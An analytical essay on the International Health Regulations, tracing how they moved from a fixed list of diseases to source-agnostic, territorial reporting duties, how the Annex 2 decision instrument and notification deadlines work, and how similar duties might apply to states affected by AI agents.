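# Territorial, Source-Agnostic Duties in the International Health Regulations and Their Possible Use for AI

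## What are the International Health Regulations, and what makes a duty territorial and source-agnostic?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the international rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health risks that may cross borders. They legally bind nearly every state in the world. Each of these States Parties must assess health events on its own territory and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any that might become an international emergency. This duty applies whether the event began with a virus, a chemical leak or an attack, and even when nobody yet knows the cause. The present Regulations date from 2005 and replaced rules that by then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

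### How WHO makes rules that bind by default

WHO is the United Nations agency for health. Its decision-making body, the World Health Assembly, meets every year and includes a delegation from every member state. The Assembly sets WHO's policies and appoints the Director-General, who heads the staff.

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) lets the World Health Assembly make binding law in two ways. Under Article 19, it can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but the treaty binds a member only when that member accepts it through its own constitutional process, which in many countries means a vote in parliament. Under Articles 21 and 22, the Assembly can adopt regulations that bind members without any action on their part. These come into force for all members after due notice, except members that tell the Director-General within a stated period that they reject the regulations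 or have reservations.

This power is unusual and narrow. Article 21 limits it to five subjects: measures against the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases and causes of death, diagnostic standards, the quality of medicines and similar products, and the advertising of those products. The IHR fall under the first of these. The Assembly could not use Article 21 to pass general rules on software.

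WHO followed this procedure in May 2022, when it wrote to all States Parties to announce amendments that the Assembly had just adopted. According to the letter, which the Government of Canada has published, the amendments would take effect after 24 months, on 31 May 2024. States had 18 months to reject them or enter reservations, and a later rejection would have no effect. For any future change, the amendments cut the 24-month period to 12 months and the 18-month period to 10. A reservation lets a state accept the rules except for some portion of them, but it must be compatible with the object and purpose of the IHR. If a third of the other states object to a reservation, the dispute can end in a vote of the Assembly.

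The default has produced very wide membership, which reached 197 States Parties with Palestine's accession in December 2025. But according to WHO, the text with the latest amendments, in force since September 2025, applies to 182 of 196 States Parties. The others had rejected one set of amendments or another, several only because their parliaments had not yet voted.

### Four definitions, from disease to emergency

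How far the duty reaches depends on four terms in Article 1.

- **Disease** is "an illness or medical condition, irrespective of origin or source", that does or could do significant harm to humans. Poisoning counts, and so does radiation sickness.
- An **event** is either an actual appearance of disease or something that happens and could lead to disease. Nobody need be ill yet.
- A **public health risk** is the likelihood of an event that may harm the health of populations, with an emphasis on events that may spread internationally or present a serious and direct danger.
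- A **public health emergency of international concern** (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that, as the Director-General has determined, endangers other states because disease could spread across borders, and may need countries to coordinate their response.

Suppose a factory spills solvent into a river. The illness the solvent causes in people who drink the water is a disease. The spill is an event as soon as it threatens a town's drinking water, even if nobody is ill yet. It is a public health risk if it is likely to harm the population, and more clearly so if the river flows into another country. It is a PHEIC only if the Director-General determines that it is extraordinary, endangers other states, and may need a joint response.

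The law professor David Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, described the four terms as concentric circles that give the IHR both breadth and focus. The image is helpful but inexact, because an event is not a kind of disease and the term includes occurrences that never make anyone ill. Moving from "disease" to "event" mostly replaces a medical category with something that happens at a place and a time, which is what a state can report. The scope narrows afterwards, with "risk" and then "emergency".

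*Ten things you need to do to implement the International Health Regulations*, a WHO guide for governments, describes the scope of the Regulations (IHR) as "purposely broad", to raise the chance that states detect and report every event with serious international consequences early. Because the scope is broad, events have to be screened. States first use the decision instrument, a flowchart in Annex 2 of the IHR, to decide which events *may* constitute a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and they must notify WHO of all of them. The Director-General then determines whether an event *is* a PHEIC, with advice from an Emergency Committee of experts. One such committee met in November 2026 over the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, after which WHO (2026) updated its recommendations. The two steps are easy to confuse. The public overview from the CDC,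 the US public health agency, presents the states' screening test as the test for a PHEIC.

No later amendment has changed the wording of the four definitions in WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005). The 2024 amendments added an alert level above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency", but reserved it for communicable diseases. A radiological disaster could therefore be a PHEIC but never a pandemic emergency. The duty to report remains as broad as before.

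### What "irrespective of origin or source" can mean

The phrase "irrespective of origin or source" appears in the definition of disease and in Article 7, which covers unexpected or unusual events. It can refer to the kind of hazard, the cause or the place of origin. The distinction matters because a rule on another subject could adopt one of these meanings without the others.

**The kind of hazard.** The IHR before 2005, and the sanitary treaties from which they descend, covered only infectious disease. The current text also covers chemical and radiological hazards. Earlier drafts named "biological, chemical, or radiological agents" in the definition of disease; the final text uses a general phrase instead, which Fidler reads as equally wide. WHO argued that a chemical or radiological release often shows up first as symptoms in patients, sometimes before anyone knows the cause, so a rule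 limited to known infections would fail when a warning is most useful. Some governments objected that other treaties and organisations already handled such accidents. WHO commissioned a legal study of the overlap, which found few conflicts, and revised the draft where there were any. Fidler was the study's main author, so his favourable account of it is not independent. Under the IHR, WHO deals with the remaining overlap by passing a notification on to the competent body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

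Fidler reads the IHR as covering natural, accidental and deliberate causes. They must cover unknown causes too, or a state could delay its report until the investigation was over. Article 6 supports this reading, because it lists the source of the risk among the details a state sends *after* its first notification, and then only "where possible". A cluster of severe pneumonia calls for the same assessment whether the microbe came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker.

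"Source-agnostic" could also mean that the duty applies regardless of where a disease originated. Fidler does not treat this as a separate meaning, and the support for it comes more from how the duty works than from the phrase itself. Article 6 covers events "within its territory" and makes no exception for a disease that arrived from elsewhere. Article 9 adds a softer duty about dangers abroad. As far as practicable, a state must inform WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a risk outside its territory, as shown by imported or exported cases, animals or insects that carry infection, or contaminated goods. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo & Uganda* (2026) gives a recent example. On 13 July 2026, German authorities informed WHO of a confirmed Ebola case in an American aid worker whom a medical flight had brought from the Democratic Republic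 of the Congo. Germany provided the information because the patient was there, although the outbreak had begun elsewhere.

A duty is fully source-agnostic when it holds across all three. For AI, the place of origin may matter most, since most countries will encounter AI systems built elsewhere.

### A duty that follows the place

A territorial duty falls on a state because something happens on its territory, whoever caused it. Much of the law on dangerous things instead puts the duty on whoever made, owned or released the hazard. For example, a manufacturer must recall a faulty product, and an operator must clean up a spill. It seems fair that the party at fault should bear the cost, but these duties do little until someone has identified that party, which usually takes much longer than finding out where people are falling ill.

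"Territorial" and "source-agnostic" are separate properties. The health treaties of the 1890s were territorial without being source-agnostic, because they required each state to report outbreaks on its own soil, but only of specified diseases. The 2005 revision of the Regulations kept the duty territorial and made it more source-agnostic.

Suppose a company in one country makes a batch of contaminated cough syrup that sickens children in another. The country where the children are ill must assess the event and notify WHO if it might be a PHEIC, even if it doesn't know where the syrup came from. The exporting country has its own duty under Article 9 to pass on evidence about the contaminated goods. Neither country may wait for the other to act.

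The IHR require that country to detect the event, report it and respond to it. States must also build the capacity to do so, with a basic deadline of five years. The IHR assign no blame for the event. No article makes a state pay compensation because an outbreak began on its territory, and a notification is not an admission of fault. The definition of "health measure" excludes law enforcement and security measures. Fidler points out that even where a state suspects a deliberate release of a weapon, WHO's task is the public health response, and WHO does not have to judge whether anyone has broken an arms-control treaty. The committee that the 2024 amendments set up to help with implementation must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way.

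A state can still breach the IHR, for instance by not disclosing an event it should have reported. Article 57 also leaves rights under other agreements untouched, so a government can pursue a polluter elsewhere. Because the duty to report doesn't depend on who caused the event, a health ministry can report early without first settling, or conceding, who was responsible. But the country that suffers the harm has to find and report it, even though it may have had no say in the activity that caused it. This burden is heaviest for poorer countries, and in the negotiations over the 2024 amendments developing countries pressed for money and access to medicines.

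### AI agents and the four states

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little or no human direction at each step. When an agent causes harm, up to four states can be connected to the harm. Suppose a company in Country A builds an agent, and a travel firm in Country B uses it to recover refunds from airlines. The agent runs on rented computers in a data centre in Country C. Because of an error, it gets into a hospital's booking system in Country D and cancels several hundred appointments.

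| Role | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer state | where the developer is based or built the system | Country A |
| Deployer state | where the person or company using the system is based | Country B |
| Hosting state | where the computers running the system stand | Country C |
| Affected state | where the system's actions take effect on people, property or computer systems | Country D |

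One country can fill several of these roles, and a single agent can run in many data centres and disrupt many hospitals at once. Country D most closely resembles the state that must report under the IHR. Nobody there built, bought or ran the agent, but the hospital's staff may be the first to notice that something is wrong. They may not know that an AI system is involved, because a software fault, a criminal or a careless employee could cause the same disruption. A duty that applied only to "AI incidents" might therefore not start until someone had worked out the cause.

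The IHR would already apply if, for example, the agent had switched off disinfection at a waterworks. On the plain words of Article 1, that would be an occurrence creating a potential for disease, whatever its cause. It is less clear whether the IHR would cover cancelled appointments, and they would not cover an attack on a bank or a land registry.

The comparison has two weak points. A patient is in one country at a time, but the agent runs in Country C and does its damage in Country D, so "within its territory" could refer to either. The IHR also rest on a fairly settled idea of harm, human illness, and AI has no agreed equivalent.

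AI rules could place a duty to detect, report and respond on the states where an AI system acts, whatever the cause and wherever the system came from, in addition to any duties on the states where companies develop it. Whether they should depends largely on whether Country D could notice and stop such an agent, and whether its report would add anything to what the developer in Country A already knows.

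## Why did the Regulations move from a list of diseases to any serious event?

The rules that became the IHR began as an arrangement about trade. Cholera epidemics spread across Europe between 1830 and 1847, and each country imposed its own quarantine on ships and travellers, so merchants faced delays and costs that varied from country to country. In 1851 European governments met in Paris for the first international sanitary conference, where they discussed cholera, plague and yellow fever. States adopted the first International Sanitary Convention only in 1892, and it dealt mainly with quarantine in the Suez Canal.

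Under the conventions that followed, a state had to tell the others about outbreaks of certain diseases on its territory, and in exchange the others had to keep their response within a fixed maximum. The stated aim of the 1893 convention was to protect health "without uselessly obstructing commercial transactions and passenger traffic". Both obligations depended on a list of diseases, because a treaty can set a maximum quarantine for cholera only if it names cholera. This dependence probably helped the list last so long, and it caused trouble later, when WHO tried to do without one.

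According to Fidler, trade also influenced the choice of diseases more than public health did. Europeans and North Americans regarded cholera, plague and yellow fever as foreign diseases that arrived by ship. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, judge the early conventions more harshly, as products of colonialism that encouraged racism and ignored smallpox and tuberculosis. Smallpox and typhus joined the main convention only in 1926. States in the Americas had adopted a longer list two years earlier in the Pan American Sanitary Code, which also included influenza, polio and typhoid.

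### How six diseases became three

By the end of the Second World War, some important trading states were party only to outdated conventions, and others to none. WHO could solve this problem with its new power to make regulations that bind states by default. In 1951 the World Health Assembly adopted the International Sanitary Regulations, which replaced 12 earlier agreements and covered six diseases: plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. In 1969 the Assembly dropped typhus and relapsing fever and renamed the rules the International Health Regulations. It removed smallpox in 1981, after the disease was eradicated.

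That left the Regulations covering the same three diseases that the delegates had discussed in 1851. The Assembly could have used its power to add others, but rich countries had lost interest. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics had reduced the threat from infection at home, and countries worried about trade barriers could turn to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade instead. WHO preferred to fight diseases where they started, and the Regulations contributed little, if anything, to the eradication of smallpox.

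The AIDS epidemic showed how little the remaining rules could do. They did not require states to report cases of HIV or AIDS. When some governments began to demand AIDS-free certificates from travellers, WHO argued that the Regulations prohibited any health document they did not provide for. Fidler finds this unpersuasive, since the same reading would have prohibited a scientifically justified certificate for any new disease. States generally ignored WHO's position. Officials considered adding AIDS to the list but decided against it, partly because governments were not reporting the diseases already on it.

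That reason suggests that the short list was only part of the problem. A longer list would not have stopped states from hiding outbreaks, since they routinely hid cholera and plague, which the rules plainly covered. It also would not have changed the rule that WHO could act only on what the affected country's own government told it. WHO broke that rule once, in 1970, when it published information about cholera in Guinea that the government had not reported. The Director-General admitted at the time that the Regulations did not support doing so.

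Fidler nevertheless names the disease-by-disease approach as the main reason the old system failed. He is surely right about new diseases, because a list can't include a disease before someone has identified it.

### From diseases to syndromes, and then to risks

In May 1995 the Assembly asked the Director-General to revise the Regulations. Air traffic had grown enormously, and most new or returning infections around the world were not among the three diseases that states had to report. Experts consulted by WHO that December proposed that states report syndromes, meaning characteristic groups of symptoms, instead of named diseases. A doctor can recognise a syndrome before a laboratory has identified the microbe. WHO's provisional draft of January 1998 left room for other syndromes but listed five: acute haemorrhagic fever and acute respiratory, diarrhoeal, jaundice and neurological syndromes.

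WHO tested reporting by syndrome in pilot studies within existing national surveillance systems, and by February 2001 had concluded that syndromes were unsuitable for a legal rule. Health services had difficulty reporting them in the field test, and WHO could not link a syndrome to preset rules for controlling its spread. The second problem came from the old exchange, because acute diarrhoea may be cholera or something much milder, and no single maximum measure fits both.

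WHO then gave up categories of illness and proposed that states report any public health risk "of urgent international concern". A decision tree, which later became the decision instrument in Annex 2, would help them to recognise one. Much of the test already existed. The 1998 draft had told states to judge the urgency of a syndrome by

- how fast it spread in the community,
- whether it killed an unexpectedly high share of patients,
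- whether it was newly recognised,
- whether it had a high political or media profile, and
- whether it had led to trade or travel restrictions.

Fixed maximum measures could not be kept after this change, so WHO would instead recommend suitable measures for each emergency. An early proposal for compulsory arbitration, which would have let a country challenge excessive restrictions on its trade, was soon dropped. Some governments evidently worried about what would happen to a country that reported honestly. In 2004 several of them suggested that WHO help find ways to support or compensate states that suffered economic damage because they had been open about an outbreak.

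A test based on an event's consequences need not be limited to infections. WHO drew this conclusion in February 2001, when it first discussed using its outbreak network for chemical, nuclear and environmental risks. Terrorism strengthened the case for a wider scope. The sect Aum Shinrikyo had released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and anthrax attacks followed in the United States in October 2001. Hospitals and health agencies would be the first line of defence against another such attack. In May 2002 the Assembly passed a resolution on health threats from biological, chemical and radionuclear material, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

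### What SARS changed

WHO had first hoped to finish the revision in 1998, but it moved the date four times, eventually to May 2004. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal infection that spread from China to other countries in 2003, ended the delay.

The old Regulations did not apply to SARS. *Wider ambit*, a Down To Earth report from the time of the revision, cited experts who believed that an earlier reform would have obliged China to report the epidemic and so prevented its spread abroad. An earlier reform could plausibly have created that duty, since even the "acute respiratory syndrome" in the 1998 draft would probably have covered SARS. It is much less certain that the duty would have prevented the spread, because states had a long record of ignoring their duty to report cholera and might have ignored this one too.

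The idea of covering every hazard predates SARS. WHO had raised chemical and nuclear risks two years before the epidemic, and an outbreak of a virus gave no particular reason to include them. Phelan and Gostin place the broadening of the Regulations after the epidemic, which is correct for the text that states adopted. SARS did add urgency, and evidence that WHO's newer methods worked. Since 1997 WHO had been collecting reports of outbreaks from unofficial sources, including the internet and non-governmental organisations, through what became the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network. Between January 1998 and March 2002 it used the network to identify and investigate 538 outbreaks in 132 countries, many of them of diseases outside the Regulations. It relied on the same approach against SARS. In May 2003 the Assembly asked the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account,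 two years before the revised Regulations made this a permanent rule.

### The drafts of 2004 and 2005

WHO sent the first complete draft to all its members in January 2004. WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2004) records consultations in all six WHO regions between March and July, and written comments from 46 states. Governments broadly supported the new approach, but many wanted a list of diseases back in the text. As a compromise, WHO included a minimum list in its second draft, in September 2004. States would always have to report smallpox, polio and SARS, and would use the decision instrument for everything else.

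More than 500 delegates from over 150 countries met in November 2004 and could not agree. The chair of the talks then prepared a new text, which appears in WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005). Square brackets marked the passages that the chair thought most needed further discussion. They enclosed the entire definition of disease and an entire article on deliberate releases.

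| Text | Causes named in the definition of disease | Diseases that states must always report | Suspected deliberate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 draft | Biological, chemical, radiological | None | Article 41: share information, materials and samples |
| September 2004 draft | The same | Smallpox, polio, SARS | Article 45: the same duty, with allowance for security and law enforcement |
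| January 2005 draft | The same, in brackets | Unchanged while experts reviewed the list | Article 45, in brackets |
| Final text, May 2005 | None; "irrespective of origin or source" | Smallpox, polio, SARS, new types of human influenza | No mention; Article 7 instead |

The brackets correspond to two disputes, one over whether a health treaty should cover chemical and radiological events at all, and the other over weapons.

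### Whether chemicals and radiation belonged

During the consultations, governments accepted that the Regulations should cover events "of biological or unknown origin". But WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004) shows that they wanted more discussion before adding chemical, radiological or deliberate events. They feared duplicated work and contradictory rules, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already dealt with nuclear accidents and the International Maritime Organization with pollution at sea.

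WHO argued that symptoms often appear before their cause is known. This was a strong argument against these governments' position because they had already agreed to include events of unknown origin. Suppose a hospital admits forty people with unexplained seizures on Monday, and on Wednesday a laboratory finds a pesticide in their blood. Under the narrower rule, the state would have to report the cluster on Monday, but its duty would lapse on Wednesday, just as it learned something other countries could use. A government that wanted to avoid reporting could also say from the start that it suspected poisoning.

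The argument is weaker for an explosion at a nuclear power station, where the cause is obvious at once and another treaty already requires a report. For cases like this, WHO also argued that the existing chemical and nuclear agreements left gaps and did not always deal adequately with health.

The study of treaty conflicts that WHO had commissioned was finished in July 2004 and bore directly on this claim. WHO's secretariat summarised the results and other specialists' advice for the negotiators that September in a paper titled *Examen et approbation des amendements proposés au Règlement sanitaire international* (2004) in its French version. The secretariat counted two rules as conflicting only if they contradicted each other or if applying one made it impossible to apply the other. If two treaties merely required reports of the same accident, it considered that duplication.

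By this standard, the secretariat found no specific conflict with the environmental treaties it examined. Those treaties require states to prevent and reduce pollution, whereas the draft Regulations covered only the response once pollution threatened to spread disease. The secretariat found one troublesome overlap among the agreements on industrial, nuclear and maritime accidents. A state bound by both the Regulations and the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident would have to report the same accident to WHO and the IAEA. However, the secretariat noted that the convention does not require any health information, so a report to the IAEA alone could leave a gap. WHO kept the double reporting requirement and added articles on cooperation with other organisations.

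Most of the real conflicts with other international law concerned quarantine, and would have arisen even if the Regulations had covered only infections and not chemicals or radiation. The January 2004 draft clashed with diplomats' immunity from compulsory health measures. It also gave travellers more protection against compulsory examination and vaccination than human rights law did. WHO rewrote both provisions. It knowingly left a third conflict in place, with a customs convention that obliges states to admit shipping containers temporarily, even though WHO might recommend turning them away in an emergency.

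The findings therefore support WHO on the narrow legal question, with some reservations. Fidler had led the underlying study, and the secretariat acknowledged that the review mostly covered only the main global agreements because time and money were limited. Comparing legal texts also cannot show how well two lines of reporting would work during an accident.

States accepted WHO's position, but the purpose of the Regulations widened much less than their scope. Phelan and Gostin complain that a "containment bias" survived the revision: the Regulations still aimed to stop disease from crossing borders and did little to prevent outbreaks from starting. That limitation also kept them from interfering with the environmental treaties.

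### Draft Article 45 and suspected attacks

The article on deliberate releases was harder to settle. In the chair's draft of January 2005, it applied when a state had evidence of "an intentional release of a biological, chemical or radionuclear agent within its territory". The state then had to give WHO all relevant public health information, and materials and samples, "for verification and response purposes".

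Governments had objected to an earlier version of this article during the 2004 consultations, saying that a criminal investigation or national security might prevent them from sharing specimens or patient data. WHO responded in September by making the duty subject to a state's security and law enforcement requirements. This avoided conflicts with police work, but it also gave any reluctant government a legitimate-sounding reason to withhold information.

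The United States wanted the article and proposed amendments to its wording at the November 2004 talks. Brazil asked for its deletion, as did Iran on behalf of the states in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. Part of the concern was that WHO would be drawn into the politics of weapons of mass destruction and lose the neutrality that lets its staff work in almost any country. The word "verification" was also awkward, because the draft used it to mean confirming the status of an event, while in arms control it means checking whether a state is obeying a treaty.

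Events outside the talks made this worry more concrete. In December 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended that WHO's Director-General keep the Security Council informed during any suspicious or overwhelming outbreak. Graham Pearson, writing about the proposal in a series on the Biological Weapons Convention, warned that this was "treading on dangerous ground". In March 2005 the Secretary-General announced that he was ready to bring an overwhelming outbreak to the Council's attention. A health ministry could now reasonably wonder whether its report to WHO would reach the Security Council.

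Ten South American countries, including Brazil, gave a different reason for deleting Article 45 in a joint paper, the Montevideo Document. They argued that the Regulations would already cover any deliberate release that posed an international health risk, so a special article was unjustified. This was a significant concession, because it meant they were not trying to exempt attacks from the duty to report. Taken at face value, their argument left little in dispute beyond the duty to hand over samples, releases too small to pose a risk abroad, and the explicit reference to intent.

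The reference to intent was itself a weakness. Under Article 45, a state's duty began only when it had evidence that somebody had released the agent on purpose. Such evidence usually comes late, and the police or intelligence services may hold it. A report would also have amounted to a public statement that an attack had taken place, which would have raised the question of who was responsible.

### How Article 7 settled the dispute

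Negotiators reached agreement at their final session, on 14 May 2005. They replaced Article 45 with Article 7 and removed every other mention of intentional release. If a state has evidence of an unusual or unexpected health event on its territory, "irrespective of origin or source", that might amount to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), Article 7 requires it to provide WHO with "all relevant public health information".

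Article 7 requires less than the draft did, because it leaves out materials and samples and applies only to events that might become international emergencies. The United States lost the duty to share samples and the explicit reference to attacks. In return it got a stricter duty to share health information, without the draft's exception for security and law enforcement.

The negotiators also limited WHO's role through two small changes to the January draft. The text in WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2005) restricts the response to public health risks, where the draft had only required it to be in proportion to them. It also adds an exclusion of law enforcement and security from "health measures". Governments that feared an arms inspectorate could cite both changes.

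Fidler criticizes the drafting of Article 7 and finds it unclear what the article adds. Article 6 already requires states to notify WHO of any event that may constitute a PHEIC, and the decision instrument already asks whether the event is unusual or unexpected. The phrase "irrespective of origin or source" also repeats the definition of disease. The criticism seems largely right as a matter of law, and it echoes what the South American states had said about Article 45. The best explanation for the overlap is probably that it let one side in the negotiations say that the Regulations still had an article covering suspected attacks, while the other could say that no article mentioned them.

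On 23 May 2005, the day the Assembly adopted the Regulations, the United States put on record its understanding that they applied to chemical, biological and radiological threats "regardless whether they are naturally occurring, accidental, or deliberate". One country's statement cannot change what a treaty means for everyone else, but Fidler considers this one an accurate account of the text. The Montevideo Document, which came from the opposite side of the dispute, supports the same conclusion.

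Article 45 had joined the question of what is happening to people's health with the question of whether anyone meant to cause it. The compromise worked because it separated them, so states must report on what is happening without WHO having to rule on intent.

The separation protects a reporting state only from judgement by WHO. The Security Council can still take up a suspected attack, and its authority under the UN Charter overrides the Regulations. A government that reports a strange outbreak therefore cannot be sure that it will be treated only as a public health matter.

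## What must a state do when a serious event appears on its territory?

Articles 5 to 12 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) require a state to detect the event, assess it, notify WHO if it may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and keep sending information afterwards. WHO and other countries also have duties, some of which can begin before the state reports the event. The current wording is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a letter to governments that marks each word the 2024 amendments added or deleted.

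An invented case illustrates the time limits. One night, the main hospital in a busy port in Country X admits 14 people with vomiting, muscle weakness and irregular heartbeats that the doctors cannot explain. Several patients had eaten fritters from stalls near the docks, and some of the stallholders had used a batter mix that may have come from Country Y.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, overnight | The hospital admits the 14 patients, and two of them die. |
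| Tuesday 2 March, 12:00 | X's health ministry receives an urgent report from the regional health office. |
| Tuesday 2 March, 18:00 | A local news website runs a story about the deaths. |
| Wednesday 3 March, 09:00 | WHO staff, who have seen the story, ask X to verify it. |
| Wednesday 3 March, 15:00 | The ministry finishes its assessment. |
| Thursday 4 March, 10:00 | Doctors in Country Z learn that a sick sailor in their care ate the fritters in X. |
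| Monday 8 March, 10:00 | With 300 people ill in X and Z, WHO's Director-General tells both governments that this looks like a PHEIC. |
| Tuesday 9 March, 11:00 | A laboratory in X finds a poisonous barium compound in the batter mix, and X informs Y. |

### Noticing that something is wrong

A government can report only events that someone has noticed, so the IHR start with surveillance. Article 5 requires each state to develop "core capacities" to prevent, detect, assess, notify and report events. Annex 1 describes these capacities for the local, intermediate and national levels of a health system.

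Local health services in every part of the country must be able to detect disease or death above the expected level for the time and place. They must immediately pass on all available essential information and start preliminary control measures. Essential information includes the source of the risk only if it is available. The hospital in the port therefore has to report the symptoms and the number of patients on Tuesday morning, even though it has no diagnosis.

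The intermediate level, here the regional health office, confirms the report and assesses it at once. If the event is urgent, the office sends the essential information to the national level. Under Annex 1, an event is urgent if, for example, it has a serious impact on public health, as two deaths in one night would, or if it is unusual or unexpected and could easily spread.

National authorities must be able to assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours, at any time of day or night. X's ministry received the regional report at noon on Tuesday, so it has until noon on Thursday to assess it.

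Under Article 4, each state also designates a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at all times and that sends the state's notifications to WHO. The office also collects information from hospitals, border posts and other government departments. This matters in X because the food safety agency and the customs service may each know something about the batter mix that the health ministry doesn't. The 2024 amendments added a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the country carries out the Regulations, and one body may do both jobs. The addition seems sensible because an office set up to answer urgent messages may have little influence over other ministries.

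A state could extend the five-year deadline for these capacities by two years if it showed a justified need and a plan, and in exceptional circumstances the Director-General could grant up to two more. For states bound since the Regulations took effect in June 2007, even the longest extension ended in 2016. The 2024 amendments added capacities such as prevention and measures against misinformation, but Article 5 sets no separate deadline for the additions.

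Villarreal (2022), in *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State*, distinguishes routine surveillance, which collects data regularly, from event-based surveillance, which looks for something out of the ordinary. The duty to notify under the IHR depends on event-based surveillance. The IHR do not expect a state to count every case of every disease. Villarreal points out that practically no health system could, and that many deliberately work with incomplete figures. X's hospital has to recognise 14 strange cases of food poisoning, but it can miss many ordinary ones without affecting the duty to notify.

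### How a state decides whether to notify

An event can enter the decision instrument, the flowchart in Annex 2, in three ways.

- **Diseases that a state must always notify.** These are smallpox, polio, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. One case is enough.
- **Diseases that a state must always assess.** The list includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. It also covers other diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue.
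- **Any other event of potential international public health concern.** This category expressly includes events whose cause or source is unknown.

Under the old Regulations, states had to notify WHO of cholera and yellow fever. Both diseases are now only on the list for assessment, along with pneumonic plague. A country where cholera is common need not notify WHO of each new case.

For events not covered by the always-notify list, officials answer four questions. Annex 2 breaks each one into more specific questions, and a "yes" to any of these counts as a "yes" to the main question.

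| Main question | Grounds for answering "yes" | X's answer on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Cases or deaths are high for that place, time or population; the impact could become high; or the country needs outside help. | Yes. Fourteen people fell ill in one night and two died. |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | The event is unusual, for example because the cause or source is unknown or the illness is more severe than expected; or it is unexpected, for example because the country had eliminated the disease. | Yes. Nobody knows the cause. |
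| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Evidence links the event to similar ones abroad; or something suggests that the harmful agent, its carrier or its host could cross a border. | Probably. Other countries may have bought the same mix. |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Similar events have led to restrictions before; the suspected source is imported or exported goods; the event is connected with an international gathering or a major tourist area; or foreign officials or international media are asking about it. | Yes. The suspected mix may be an import. |

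If the answer to any two of the four questions is "yes", the state must notify WHO. Otherwise it does not notify yet, and it reassesses the event when more information becomes available.

Annex 2 makes an unknown cause a reason to report an event, though a government might otherwise treat it as a reason to wait. The annex lists an unknown cause as an example of an unusual event, so a government that does not know what is making people ill has good grounds for one "yes" and needs only one more. The deaths and their unknown cause would be enough to require X to notify, even if nobody had thought of the batter mix. If the doctors had immediately recognised a familiar kind of food poisoning from a local kitchen, X might not have had to notify.

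The always-notify list works on the same logic. Under Annex 2, a case of any of the four diseases is unusual or unexpected and may have a serious public health impact, so the Assembly has in effect answered two of the questions in advance.

Needing outside help also counts towards notification. A country with few laboratories will reach two "yes" answers sooner than a rich one facing the same poisonings. This is reasonable if notification is meant to get help, but it means countries with weaker health systems have to draw attention to themselves more often.

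The threshold is fairly low and vague. Officials have to decide what counts as a "serious" impact or a "significant" risk, and the examples in Annex 2 are not binding. The question about travel and trade restrictions is particularly awkward because a government must estimate the same economic damage that may tempt it not to report the event. To make the answers more consistent, WHO issued guidance for focal points with case scenarios, which experts and users reviewed in Geneva in October 2008.

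Researchers evaluated the decision instrument in 2009 and 2010. According to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, a University of Ottawa team studied how well focal points knew the instrument, how they used it and whether they found it helpful. A University of Geneva survey examined how reliable the assessments were. The researchers concluded that the obstacles to notification were probably problems within countries, such as weak surveillance, poor communication between offices and fear of trade restrictions, rather than Annex 2 itself. This is plausible, but the studies date from the first years of the new rules, and the Ottawa work relied partly on users' opinions of the instrument, which don't show whether officials apply it consistently.

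The 2024 amendments made two changes to Annex 2. They deleted "wild-type" from the polio entry, so states must now also notify cases caused by circulating vaccine-derived virus. They also named clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause among the events that states must assess. Phelan and Gostin think this second change reflects the experience with COVID-19, and they note that it adds little in law because such clusters would probably have required an assessment anyway. The change does not make notification automatic, but it helps officials who see a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, because they can now find it described in the flowchart.

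### A deadline that runs from the assessment

If the assessment shows that an event is notifiable, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours, through its focal point and by the most efficient means of communication available. X's ministry finished its assessment at 15:00 on Wednesday, so it must notify WHO by 15:00 on Thursday. Annex 1 is slightly stricter, requiring states to be able to notify WHO "immediately" after such an assessment.

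The notification must also cover any health measure the state has taken in response. If the city has closed the fritter stalls, X could comply with a short message stating that 14 people were ill and two had died, that the cause was unknown but investigators suspected a batter mix, and that the stalls were shut.

The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first death or the hospital's first report, and Article 6 sets no time limit for the assessment itself. The 48-hour limit appears only in Annex 1, which requires a state to be *able* to meet it. If X used both periods in full, it could notify as late as noon on Friday, three days after the regional report reached the ministry and more than three and a half days after the first admissions. If the ministry had a capable team but left the report unread for a week, X could still argue that it had not breached Article 6, though the argument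 would be weak because states must carry out their treaties in good faith.

Several governments tried to close this gap by proposing a 48-hour limit in Article 6 itself. WHO's (2023) compilation of proposed amendments includes two versions, one from Russia and Malaysia and the other from India, the United States and New Zealand. In both, the 48 hours would have begun when the focal point received the relevant information. The Assembly adopted neither, and the core duty to notify is the same as in 2005. Phelan and Gostin attribute the cautious wording of the amendments on notification to governments that knew the value of early reports but still guarded their sovereignty.

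The proposals would have made delay in the capital easier to identify as a breach, but they would have done less about delay elsewhere. If X's regional office had held the hospital's report until the weekend, the 48 hours would not have started before then.

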